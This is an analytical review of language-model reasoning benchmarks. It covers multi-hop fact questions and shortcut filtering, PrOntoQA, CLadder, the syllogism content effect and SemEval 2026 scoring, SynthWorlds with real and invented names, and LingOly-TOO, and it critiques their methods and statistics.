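One group of prompts asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name an airport bears, and the versions differ in how they identify the city that the airport serves:

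| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani didn't filter these prompts for shortcuts, and they probably have some. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so only about six elements are likely answers. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might also guess the inventor without identifying the city. A model that relied on such guesses should do about equally well on all four versions, but Astra's accuracy falls from 100% to 20% as the description gets longer, so Astra seems to use the description at least in part.

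Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design is responsible, since it would give the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That fits what Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in their small network. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model being generally more intelligent, and 24 handwritten prompts can't establish which explanation is right.

### Shortcuts in the graph

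Some shortcuts come from the knowledge base itself. Its triples form a graph, with entities as nodes and relations as links, and a question designed to take two steps through this graph may need only one.

Tests of systems that predict missing links often include two-step queries that require only one prediction. The designer hides some of the links, and the system has to answer queries that depend on them. If a query's path has one hidden link and one visible link, the system only has to predict the hidden one. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) cites a count in which 98.1% of the two-step query-answer pairs in the usual benchmarks were of this kind and 1.9% required predicting both links. A newer benchmark has 10,000 pairs of each kind. According to *Counting Still Counts* (2025), the leading methods do much worse when they have to predict every link.

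Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, cause a related problem because they connect almost everything to everything else. In a medical graph, diabetes may link to blood and blood to bone fractures. This two-step path does not show why diabetes makes fractures more likely.

In *Shattering the Shortcut*, Zi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such paths in ShatterMed-QA, a set of 10,558 medical questions in English and Chinese. They built a graph from medical texts and left out every entity that appeared more than 50 times, along with a list of generic terms such as "patient" and "treatment". With "blood" removed, the path from diabetes to fractures has four steps: sugar-altered compounds build up in the body, they suppress the cells that form bone, the bone weakens, and it breaks.

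A language model then wrote a patient's story for each two-step path without naming the bridge entity. One of the wrong options came from a neighboring path, so that it would also be medically plausible.

Zi and colleagues prove that removing nodes from a graph can never shorten the shortest path between any two that remain. In practice, removing nodes lengthened the average shortest path by only 1% to 2%, from 3.549 to 3.603 steps in the Chinese graph and from 2.772 to 2.802 in the English one.

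Pruning's effect on scores is unknown, because Zi and colleagues didn't compare questions from the pruned graph with questions from the original. They took lower scores on Hard questions than on Easy ones as evidence that pruning works, but both kinds came from the pruned graph. The drop was also mostly limited to smaller models. In English, Gemma 2 9B fell from 77.2% to 55.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%.

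GPT-5-mini reportedly chose the plausible wrong option in 53% of its errors, compared with the 33% expected from random errors. It made only 66 errors on 2,019 Hard questions, so the 53% amounts to 35 questions, or 1.7% of the total. And a model that lacks the relevant fact would naturally pick the most plausible alternative, whether or not it was following a hub.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Three physicians reviewed the 327 Hard questions in Chinese and judged 21 incorrect, 9 out of date and 33 ambiguous. GPT-4.1-mini missed only 10 of the 327, so it must have matched the answer key on at least 11 of the 21 incorrect questions. It was also one of the models that rated the questions for quality, which may have favored questions whose keyed answers similar models tend to give.

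Removing hubs also addresses the wrong kind of shortcut for a test like this, because the models answered from memory, without access to the graph. If their training text links diabetes to fractures directly, deleting "blood" from the graph doesn't remove that link. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a more direct precaution. Its question generator penalizes the 1% of nodes with the most links and discards any path whose two ends are already directly linked. This still catches only the direct links that the graph records.

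### What filtering costs

People usually ask two-step questions about closely related things. For example, a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" involves two people whose names appear together on thousands of pages. A filter that removes such pairs leaves questions like the one about Tesla's age and the periodic table, which people wouldn't normally ask outside a test. It also reduces the variety of relations, because many of the most natural combinations link people to places and countries mentioned in the same articles. Greenblatt acknowledges that the number-based questions aren't very diverse.

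The remaining questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Rare pairs tend to involve less familiar facts, and a model can answer a direct question about a fact yet fail to use that fact in the middle of a chain. The 21-point rise for Opus 4 on better-known facts suggests that familiarity matters, but Gemini's drop on the same facts shows that it doesn't always help.

Like the name filter for LAMA, these filters may also discard questions that a model answers by the proper route, since the model could still reach Ono through Lennon. The loss may be greater for stronger models, which have learned more associations. Biran and colleagues dropped 11,686 queries for Llama 3 70B and 7,964 for Pythia 12B, so the two models were no longer tested on the same set. To compare models fairly, a designer would have to use only the queries that survive for all of them, which makes the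 set smaller and even more unusual.

A good score on a filtered set is strong evidence that a model can combine facts, but a poor estimate of how often it does so on ordinary questions. An unfiltered score may estimate that better, but it can't show how the model found its answers. Reporting both scores for each type of bridge entity would take little extra work, since the designer has to run the unfiltered questions anyway to decide which to remove.

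## The same logic with true, counterfactual and nonsense content

Filtering out guessable questions changes the mix of questions. Researchers can avoid this by keeping an item's logical form and changing only its words, as in the three versions of Otto's item. The label stays the same, so any difference in scores must come from the words or from something that changed along with them.

Each change of words does two things at once. Nonsense content ("every brivet is a tolmer") removes any help from memory, but it also adds words that the model has rarely or never seen. Counterfactual content ("every bird is a tulip") keeps the words familiar, but what the model remembers now contradicts the premises. Using all three versions helps to separate these effects, because different ways of answering should produce different scores:

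| How the model answers | True | Counterfactual | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons from the premises alone | High | High | High |
| Recalls facts and ignores the premises | High | Chance or below | Chance |
| Reasons, but conflicting memories interfere | High | Lower | High |
| Reasons, but has trouble with rare words | High | High | Lower |

A model that answers from memory can score below chance on counterfactual items, depending on how the designer makes them. If a program shuffles real categories at random, the remembered answer matches the label about half the time. If the designer picks items whose remembered answer contradicts the label, the model gets them all wrong.

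Real models may combine several of these patterns. Equal scores on nonsense and counterfactual items can also be a coincidence, if strange words lower a model's score as much as conflicts with memorized facts do.

### PrOntoQA

Saparov and He built PrOntoQA partly to make this comparison. Their program generates a chain of 3 to 10 categories, some with a property attached ("every carnivore is not herbivorous"). It puts a named individual in a random category and walks up the chain for the chosen number of hops. The last statement it reaches, or its negation, becomes the question. The program prints the rules in the order the proof uses them or in reverse.

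For nonsense items, the categories have names such as "wumpus" and "numpus". For counterfactual items, the program puts real names into a random chain, which tends to produce statements such as "all mammals are cats". For true items, it picks one of three ontologies that Saparov and He wrote by hand.

Each item also has a distractor, like the rule about tulips in Otto's item, but a model could still choose the right rule by counting how often each category is mentioned. The distractor's category appears nowhere else in the rules, while the category in the proof also appears in the rules that link the chain.

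Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 items each on six OpenAI models. Each prompt contained eight solved items with written proofs, followed by one to solve. With 400 items, a score's margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points. Only text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, did better than chance.

That model did much better on true content than on nonsense content, and slightly worse on counterfactual content than on nonsense. Its accuracy on true items did not fall between 3 hops and 5, because it could use what it already knew to skip steps. On 5-hop nonsense items with the rules in reverse order, only 54.5% of its proofs were correct. Sampling 40 proofs per item and choosing the best-supported one gave 56% correct on a set of 100 items.

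The model seems to have reasoned from the premises, with a lot of help from memory when they matched what it had memorized. Pure reasoning would give equal scores on all three versions, and pure recall would leave the model at chance on the nonsense items, so neither fits these results.

### What else changed with the words

The true items differed from the others in more than their content. Three ontologies supplied all of them, while the program made a new random ontology for each nonsense or counterfactual item. The eight solved items in a true-content prompt came from the same three ontologies as the test item. If the program chose each ontology equally often, the chance that none of the eight shared the test item's ontology was

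(2/3)⁸ = 3.9%.

About 96% of these prompts included a solved proof from the same ontology before the one the model had to write. Part of the model's advantage on true content may have come from copying those proofs rather than from prior knowledge.

The nonsense items had the opposite problem. Saparov and He print two items that use the same ten invented names in different orders. Every zumpus is a tumpus in one and a numpus in the other. When such items share a prompt, the solved proofs link words in ways that the test item contradicts. The names also look very alike, which real category names rarely do.

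A cleaner comparison would consistently rename the categories in the three hand-written ontologies and change nothing else. The repeated rules would then help equally in the original and renamed versions, so any remaining gap would come from the words.

### Checking the proof as well as the label

A model can guess the correct label by luck, so Saparov and He also checked the written proofs. PrOntoQA's sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program can translate each step back into logic and test whether it follows from the premises and the earlier steps. A proof counts as correct if acceptable steps connect the premises to the conclusion, even if the model also wrote invalid steps.

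The strictest standard accepts only steps that apply one rule once and belong to the expected proof. The loosest also accepts skipped steps and general rules that follow from two others, such as "every cat is a mammal" from "every cat is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is a mammal". Across the 48 experiments, label accuracy matched proof scores poorly under the strictest standard and best under the loosest. Saparov and He concluded that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning and that the loosest standard is the best way to score proofs. This is somewhat circular, since agreement with label accuracy supports the loosest standard only if label accuracy is already a good measure.

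The loose standard is also weakest on true content. Suppose the model writes "Fae is a cat. Fae is a mammal." The program accepts the second sentence because it follows from the premises by way of "carnivore". But the model may have drawn on its training data for the fact that cats are mammals. Training data can't supply the facts in nonsense items, so a correct proof there is much better evidence that the model used the premises.

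In the model's proofs for the 5-hop nonsense items, about 93% of the steps were exactly of the expected kind and only 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first mistake was usually a valid step in an unhelpful direction. In one item, the model correctly worked out that Alex was a dumpus, and the rule "every dumpus is not hot" would have settled the question. Instead, the model applied "dumpuses are vumpuses", never returned to the useful rule, and gave the wrong answer. Such mistakes were much rarer with true content.

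### Causal questions

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, also varies the content. A program computes each answer from a formal causal model. In one question, talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, and their correlation among admitted students is −0.66. The task is to decide whether talent affects effort in that group. The answer is no, because looking only at admitted students creates the correlation.

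Some questions use ordinary variables. "Anti-commonsensical" ones replace one variable with something unrelated, so that ear shape affects tar in the lungs, and "nonsensical" ones use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". Vamosi (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, tested two newer reasoning models and listed the earlier GPT-4 results from CLadder's makers:

| Accuracy (%) | Commonsensical | Anti-commonsensical | Nonsensical |
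|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4 with guided steps | 69.3 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.6 | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 84.7 | 83.1 |

Changing the content moved none of these scores by more than 2.6 points. The kind of causal question mattered far more. Qwen3 scored 93.8% on questions about associations but 71.5% on questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

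Invented words were GPT-4's best category and the newer models' worst. The newer models may find unfamiliar words slightly harder, but the gaps are too small to be sure. Their scores are for answers given before they debated each other, and a random draw decided which model answered each question first, so each score probably covers only about half the questions. A two-point gap between categories could therefore be chance.

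Models probably get less help from memory on CLadder than on PrOntoQA. Knowing that smoking puts tar in the lungs is little help if the answer depends on probabilities that a program made up for the question. Linking ear shape to tar is odd, but it doesn't reverse a fact the model has learned. Vamosi also told the models in the prompt to accept answers that go against common sense, which may have reduced any effect of content. Both models came out after CLadder, so they may have been trained on its questions.

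### Validity against belief

In PrOntoQA's true items, the correct answer is also the believable one. Syllogisms make it easier to pull the two apart. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

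| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

Someone who judges only by belief will wrongly accept the argument about roses and wrongly reject the one about whales. Psychologists call it a content effect when the believability of an argument's content changes judgments of its validity. Jonathan Evans and colleagues documented the effect in people in 1983, so a model that shows it may still be able to reason about as well as many people do.

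SylloBio-NLI fills syllogism templates with content from biomedical ontologies. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) reports that models scored between 23% and 70% on it without worked examples. That range alone doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the logic and how much from the terminology.

Poddar and colleagues matched the content more closely. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made a nonsense version of each, so an argument about calculators, machines and computers became one about blargs, zimons and glorps. They then added a copy of all 80 with the order of the premises swapped, for a total of 160 items. They tested 14 models with four kinds of prompt and three settings for randomness.

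Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 99.6%, followed by GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and DeepSeek V3.1. Llama 3.2 1B scored 51.9%, barely better than guessing.

Poddar and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 models did better when validity agreed with belief than when it conflicted, by an average of 10.8 points across all 14. This average is misleading because they counted the 80 nonsense items as unbelievable. Their totals imply the following breakdown:

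| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Validity agrees with belief in the 18 valid believable items and the 64 invalid unbelievable ones. A model that called every argument invalid would get 64 of these 82 items correct (78%), but only 20 of the other 78 (26%). This difference would count as a belief bias of 52 points, even though the model's answers didn't depend on content.

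Llama 3.2 3B comes close to doing this. It recognized only 16% of the valid arguments, and its reported bias of 46.9 points was the largest in the study. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, tended to accept too many arguments, and its reported bias was −13.7 points. The large biases of the weaker models are therefore weak evidence about belief.

A better indication is how often a model changed its answer between an ordinary item and its nonsense version. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.8% of cases, and the rest of the top six in 1.2% to 7.9%. For seven of the other eight models, the figure was between 17% and 24%. The exception, Llama 3.2 3B, seldom changed its answer because it was nearly always "invalid". Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

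### Scoring the content effect

In 2026 SemEval, a series of competitions for language systems, set a task on this problem. In one item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The English test has 191 syllogisms in four groups of about 48: valid and plausible (VP), valid and implausible (VU), invalid and plausible (IP), and invalid and implausible (IU).

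If each abbreviation stands for a system's accuracy on that group, the content effect is

CE = (|VP − VU| + |IP − IU| + |VP − IP| + |VU − IU|) / 4,

and the ranking uses

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

Accuracy and content effect (CE) are both in percentage points, and the combined score depends heavily on this choice of units. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of 96.34% and a CE of 2.15 for their system, which gives a combined score of 96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15) = 44.86. If they had written the CE as a fraction, 0.0215, the score would have been 94.3.

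The score is also extremely sensitive to single errors. The leaderboard in Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, includes results that match these cases:

| Errors on 191 items | Accuracy | Content effect | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One | 99.48 | 1.06 | 57.68 |
| Four, one in each group | 97.91 | 0.02 | 95.81 |

One error in a group of 47 lowers that group's accuracy by 2.13 percentage points. Two of the four differences in the formula include that group, so the content effect is 2 × 2.13 / 4 = 1.06, and the score falls by 42 points. A system with four errors spread evenly across the groups ranks higher than a system with one error.

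### What the score measures besides content

Only the first two differences in the formula compare plausible arguments with implausible ones. The last two compare valid arguments with invalid ones, so a system that tends to answer "invalid" gets a high content effect whatever the arguments are about.

A system tested by Akinfaderin and Diallo is a clear example. A language model translated each syllogism into logic, and a solver called Z3 judged the result. Accuracy was 50.5% on VP, 53.9% on VU, 98.0% on IP and 97.2% on IU. Plausibility made a difference of 3.4 points among valid arguments and 0.8 among invalid ones, while validity made differences of 47.5 and 43.3. These numbers give a content effect of 23.8, of which about 96% has nothing to do with plausibility. (The published figure is 26.3, because Akinfaderin and Diallo averaged it over five subsets of the data.)

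The cause was mistranslation by the language model. A valid argument almost always becomes invalid when mistranslated, but an invalid one usually stays invalid, so the solver still gives the expected answer.

Chance adds to the content effect too. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what to expect from a system that is equally accurate on all four groups. Let a be its accuracy as a fraction and N the number of items in a group. Its measured accuracy on one group varies by chance with a variance of 100²a(1 − a)/N, and the difference between two groups has twice that variance. The formula uses absolute values, so positive and negative differences can't cancel out. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so the expected content effect is about

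200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

With an accuracy of 98% and 48 items per group, the content effect expected from chance alone is 2.3, enough to lower the combined score to about 45. At the accuracy Li and colleagues report, it is 3.1. Their measured content effect of 2.15 is smaller, so it is no evidence that plausibility influenced their system.

Kartáč and colleagues compared the competition's English results with simulations of an unbiased system. Only four submissions had a content effect larger than chance could easily explain. Adding items to the test would help, but only slowly. Even with 1,000 items, one error would lower an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points.

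### Systems that remove the content

At least nine of the 35 entries in the English ranking got a perfect score. Several top systems did so by removing the content words from the arguments. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters, such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." A program then identified the argument's form and looked it up in a table. There are 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that uses a table of the 24 valid forms.

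In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model on syllogisms that a program had generated from rules, and added a penalty to discourage it from relying on plausibility. Their system came first, with perfect scores, in two versions of the task, one with irrelevant premises and one with 12 languages. A perfect score after this kind of training may not carry over to other kinds of logic problem, as BERT's results on SimpleLogic showed.

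Content can't affect a lookup table, but it can affect the translation that comes before it. When Akinfaderin and Diallo used Z3 to settle close votes among five combinations of model and prompt, it overturned 11 correct majorities. All 11 were valid arguments that the language model had mistranslated, and eight had unbelievable content. In one of them, the model apparently translated "no humans that are not made of glass" as "no humans are made of glass". Eleven cases are too few to show that absurd sentences are harder to translate, but it would not be surprising if they were.

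Changing the words can also change the logic by accident. One English item uses "dog", "canine" and "poodle" as its three categories. In the French version, both "dog" and "canine" became *chien*, so a premise turned into "every creature that is a dog is a dog". The argument no longer had three categories, and the program that Muhamad and colleagues used rejected it, but it was still marked valid in the answer key. A comparison between languages or vocabularies works only if someone has checked that the logical form stayed the same.

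### Plausibility inside the model

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi looked for the source of the content effect in models' internal activity. They found that models represent validity and plausibility linearly, each as a direction in the space of internal vectors. The two directions are strongly aligned, so a vector that points towards "plausible" also points partly towards "valid".

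This would explain why a believable conclusion can make an argument seem valid to a model that has some grasp of logic. One would also expect the overlap from training on ordinary text, where people mostly give sound arguments for things that are true. Akinfaderin and Diallo cite work by Kim, Valentino and Freitas, who traced how models carry out a syllogism in three stages and found that other parts of the network that encode beliefs about the world interfere with the result.

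We can't tell from the alignment inside a model how many answers that alignment changes. A model may represent the two ideas similarly and still distinguish them well enough to judge nearly every simple syllogism correctly.

### How far content still moves scores

On short syllogisms, plausibility now makes little measurable difference to the better models. Gemini 3 Flash, answering directly without the lookup table, got about 98% of the English competition items right. Its content effect was 2.13, compared with the roughly 2 that chance alone would produce at that accuracy.

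Even Gemini's few errors are doubtful evidence of plausibility bias. Muhamad and colleagues attribute two of them to this bias and print one as an example. Its premises are that no bikes are cars and that all bikes are vehicles, and its conclusion is that some vehicles are bikes. The answer key lists this argument as invalid. But the competition follows Aristotle in assuming that the categories in such statements have members, so the conclusion follows from the second premise, and Gemini's answer of "valid" was reasonable. Kartáč and colleagues found an item of the same form about birds and classed it as logically valid, though not a proper syllogism because "birds" appears in all three statements.

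Some labels in the training data were also plainly wrong. Kartáč and colleagues' system made 21 errors on 500 training items, and they traced ten of these to incorrect labels and only two to clear mistakes by the system. The premises of one item are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and its conclusion is that no birds can fly. The argument is valid but was labelled "invalid", the same mistake that a reader swayed by belief would make. They found no such errors in the test set, though disputes over form remained.

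Plausibility had a similarly small effect on the five-way vote of Llama 4 and Qwen3-32B models. Before any correction by Z3, the vote correctly classified 90.2% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 91.9% when it was not. For valid arguments, the scores were 95.9% and 96.0%. With about 240 items in each group, chance could easily account for both gaps.

Smaller models do worse. Qwen3 4B, answering directly, got 84.2% of the 500 training items right, with a content effect of 14.7, compared with about 3.7 expected by chance. When Kartáč and colleagues gave it the arguments as logical formulas instead, its accuracy fell to 79.2% and the content effect rose to 20.2. The formulas still named categories with ordinary words, so formal notation alone did not remove the content. Some of this effect may again be a preference for one answer over the other.

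Unfamiliar words can still matter much more than belief does. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped 28 points on SimpleLogic-style items with random character strings, far more than any change the better models showed on syllogisms. The SimpleLogic-style items needed up to 11 steps, while a syllogism needs one, and a random string is harder to keep track of than "blarg". The size of the drop therefore depends on the kind of nonsense and how often the model has to use it. Invented names that sound like real ones, as in the SynthWorlds benchmark, should cause a smaller drop.

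The syllogism results are also near the ceiling, which leaves little room for content to make a difference. Logic problems without any content can be much harder. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave models several small worlds described only with the symbols P, Q, R and S, marked some of the objects in each, and asked for one formula that picks out the marked objects in every world. When the models had all the facts, the best model, Grok 4, solved 50.7% of the 375 problems. Meaningful words could still help or mislead a model on problems this hard, even if it judges every syllogism correctly.

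## The same facts with real and invented names

Many practical tasks, unlike a three-sentence syllogism, require a model to find and combine facts from several documents. Some researchers set such tasks in fictional worlds, like those PhantomWiki generates, so that the model can't answer from memory. A low score is then hard to interpret, because the model may reason poorly, or it may reason well but lack the background knowledge it usually has about real people and places. A high score shows that the model can do the task without that knowledge, but not how much it normally relies on it.

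In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two sets of documents that state the same facts, one with real names and one with invented names. They then gave models the same tasks on each set.

### Building two matching worlds

The program starts from popular Wikipedia topics and follows their links in Wikidata 11 times to collect connected facts. A few relations, such as "located in", are so common that they would crowd out the others, so the program chooses a relation with probability proportional to its number of available facts raised to the power 0.4. If an entity has 100 facts of one kind and one of another, the common kind is only about 6 times as likely to be chosen, instead of 100 times. The program then keeps a densely connected core in which every entity has at least 19 links.

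Next, a language model renames everything with a proper name, following two rules:

- The new name must fit the type of thing, so the Nile River can become the Lora River but not the Lora Pavilion.
- Names that derive from one another must still do so. If Vancouver becomes Metronis, George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis.

Ordinary words such as "dog" and "oxygen" stay the same. The program adds 39 years to every date, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. It leaves out populations and physical measurements, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest even under an invented name.

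GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, then writes a document about each entity in the renamed world. The renamed version comes first because a model writing about Austria might mention Vienna from memory, but it has no memorized facts about an invented country. The model marks each name with a code for its entity so that it can produce the real version by swapping the original names and dates back in.

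As a final check, Gu and colleagues give GPT-5-mini each renamed document, tell it that the names are fake, and ask it to identify the real subject. They drop every page whose subject it identifies. The final dataset has 6,290 pages in each world, covering 161,000 facts, and cost $372 in model fees.

### Measuring the gap

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = P_R − P_S,

where P_R is a model's score in the real-name world and P_S its score on the same tasks in the renamed world. They measure the gap once when the model has only its memory and again when it can use the documents.

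One task has 1,200 multi-hop questions that combine two to four facts, each from a different page, such as "Where does the chairperson of Sirindhorn, Princess Royal's family live?" The scores are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. The table gives the real-name score, the renamed score and the gap, in that order. "Repeated searches" means the model alternates between reasoning and looking for more documents.

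| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated searches | All needed documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 / 21.4 | 49.8 / 24.4 / 25.4 | 54.3 / 38.1 / 16.2 | 88.1 / 90.1 / −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 / 18.8 | 37.3 / 17.2 / 20.1 | 46.8 / 38.3 / 8.5 | 75.4 / 80.3 / −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 / 19.8 | 43.5 / 22.1 / 21.5 | 38.3 / 23.6 / 14.7 | 73.6 / 82.8 / −9.2 |
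| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 / 15.5 | 41.0 / 20.2 / 20.8 | 30.7 / 18.4 / 12.3 | 66.4 / 76.7 / −10.3 |

For GPT-5-mini without documents, the gap is 21.6 − 0.2 = 21.4 points. One gap in the table is off by 0.1 because of rounding. In the first column, the scores with invented names are all below 2, so the invented names prevent the models from answering from memory.

The other task has 1,000 pairs of pages. A model has to get from the first page to the second by clicking links, with a limit of 30 steps. In one version it sees only the links on each page, and in the other it also sees the text. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which it arrived, in the same order as before:

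| Model | Links only | Links and text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 / 19.8 / 31.0 | 52.3 / 30.6 / 21.7 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 45.3 / 17.4 / 27.9 | 49.4 / 31.6 / 17.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.6 / 16.2 / 27.4 | 45.4 / 28.5 / 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 / 16.2 / 23.7 | 45.6 / 30.3 / 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 / 15.6 / 20.5 | 41.5 / 28.0 / 13.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 / 13.2 / 15.4 | 31.5 / 22.4 / 9.1 |

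The page text helped every model more in the renamed world. GPT-5-mini gained 10.8 points there but only 1.5 in the real-name world, where it already knew much of the pages' content. When it was given only links, its written reasoning mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page in 48% of steps. In one example, a model heading for Brussels reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to Belgian topics. This is a sensible way to navigate, but it isn't evidence that the model could navigate unfamiliar documents.

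### Finding documents and reading them

The last column of the question table shows the results when the models received every document they needed, plus enough irrelevant ones to make ten. All four did better with invented names. So on these questions, the models could combine unfamiliar facts at least as well as familiar ones once they had them.

Much of the gap in the middle columns seems to come from the search. With GPT-5-mini, the top five results after one search included 56.1% of the needed documents in the real-name world but only 45.0% in the renamed one. The search system, HippoRAG 2, uses language models to index the documents and match them to questions, and these models may also work better with familiar names. A benchmark that reported only the final answers would count this difference in search results as a failure of reasoning.

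Some of the narrowing with repeated searches is also simple arithmetic. Suppose a model can answer a share s of the questions from the documents and a share m from memory, and the two are independent. Its real-name score is then s + (1 − s)m, and the gap is

KA = (1 − s)m.

The gap shrinks as the documents become more useful, even if the model relies on memory just as much. For GPT-5-mini, m is 0.216, so the formula gives a gap of 16.3 points after one search and 13.4 after repeated searches. The actual gaps were 25.4 and 16.2. The comparison is rough because F1 isn't a share of questions, but real names seem to have given the model an extra advantage of about 9 points after one search and 3 after repeated searches. The better search results for real names could explain this extra advantage.

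The gap can shrink even when a system gets worse, so it is only meaningful alongside the two scores used to calculate it. When gpt-oss-20b switched from one search to repeated searches, its gap narrowed from 20.8 to 12.3, but both scores fell. Gu and colleagues say that the gpt-oss models had trouble following the required format.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the negative gaps occur because memory distracts models from the documents. Faulty questions may also contribute. One of the six example questions in their paper treats Princess Margaret of Connaught as the godparent of the German emperor William I, who was more than 80 years older than she was. A model that has learned some history might reject this premise, but invented names would hide the error. Another example asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which appears to be an invented name that the program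 failed to change back. Such an error could lower only the real-name score.

Two bad examples out of six don't establish an error rate. In the human checks, two researchers compared 798 facts with the documents and found no contradictions, and a third approved all 30 pairs of questions in a sample. But the first check would not catch a document that repeats a mistake in its source.

### What a plausible name preserves

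Nonsense names such as "wumpus", which PrOntoQA uses, remove type information as well as memorized facts. A reader can't tell whether a wumpus is a person, a city or a prize, and so can't use the general knowledge that people have birthplaces and cities have mayors. Invented names that show the type, such as "Lora River", are meant to remove only the facts. If a model does worse with nonsense names, the cause may be the missing facts, the missing types or both.

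Some of the invented names in SynthWorlds are less descriptive than the real names they replace. In its sample pages, the Locus Award for Best Fantasy Novel becomes The Literary Lantern, and the Brockhaus and Efron Encyclopedic Dictionary becomes Dreamt Compilation. Someone who has never heard of the Locus Award can tell from the real name, but not from the invented one, that it is a prize for fantasy novels. This matters most in the links-only task, where the model has only the names to work with. Part of the performance gap between real and invented names on that task probably comes from this difference, so the gap overstates the value of memory.

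An invented name can also turn out to be real. The Nuttall Encyclopædia becomes The Midnight Library, the title of a 2020 novel by Matt Haig.

The experiment had no third version with nonsense names, so it doesn't show how much the type information matters. BRINK doesn't show this either, because replacing its random numbers with the real names restored both the types and the remembered facts.

### What else changes with the names

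By definition, the whole difference between the worlds counts as an effect of knowledge in the knowledge advantage gap. But the invented names are also rarer than real ones, which may make them harder to process. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for a model, is likely to break "Kytarathia" into more pieces than "England". Gu and colleagues don't control for how rare the names are or how many pieces they are split into.

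When all documents were supplied, scores were higher with invented names than with real ones, which is some evidence that rare names aren't a serious obstacle to reading. Still, two effects could be partly canceling out, with unfamiliar names making the renamed version harder and distracting memories or faulty questions making the original harder. The results also don't cover searching, where unfamiliar names may cause the most difficulty.

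One possible control is to swap real names among things of the same type, so that Lima's facts appear under "Vancouver". The names would then be equally common in both versions, although the facts would conflict with what a model has memorized. Another is to make the invented names familiar by training the model on unrelated text that uses them.

Writing the documents for the renamed world first mostly helps, because it gives both worlds the same sentences, but it makes the real-name pages rather odd. The sample page on Mumbai describes it as "a large urban centre on the continent Asia" and omits that it is in India. A page written about the real Mumbai would probably contain more of the links and context that a knowledgeable model would predict, so the gaps in the real-name pages may not match those on ordinary web pages.

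Models may also come to recognize the disguised pages. The fixed shift changes only the year of each date, so England's rule over Mumbai, from 11 May 1661 to 27 March 1668, becomes 11 May 1700 to 27 March 1707. A model that recognized one page could work out the shift and undo it on the others. The only check of whether the pages were recognizable used GPT-5-mini, and today's stronger models might identify more of them. The shift also produces strange dates, such as 2043 for an author's prize.

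### Language puzzles in disguise

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment using 82 expert-written problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each problem gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver works out the grammar and translates new ones. A model that already knows the language can translate without working out the grammar. For example, GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even after the researchers had removed the examples it was supposed to learn from.

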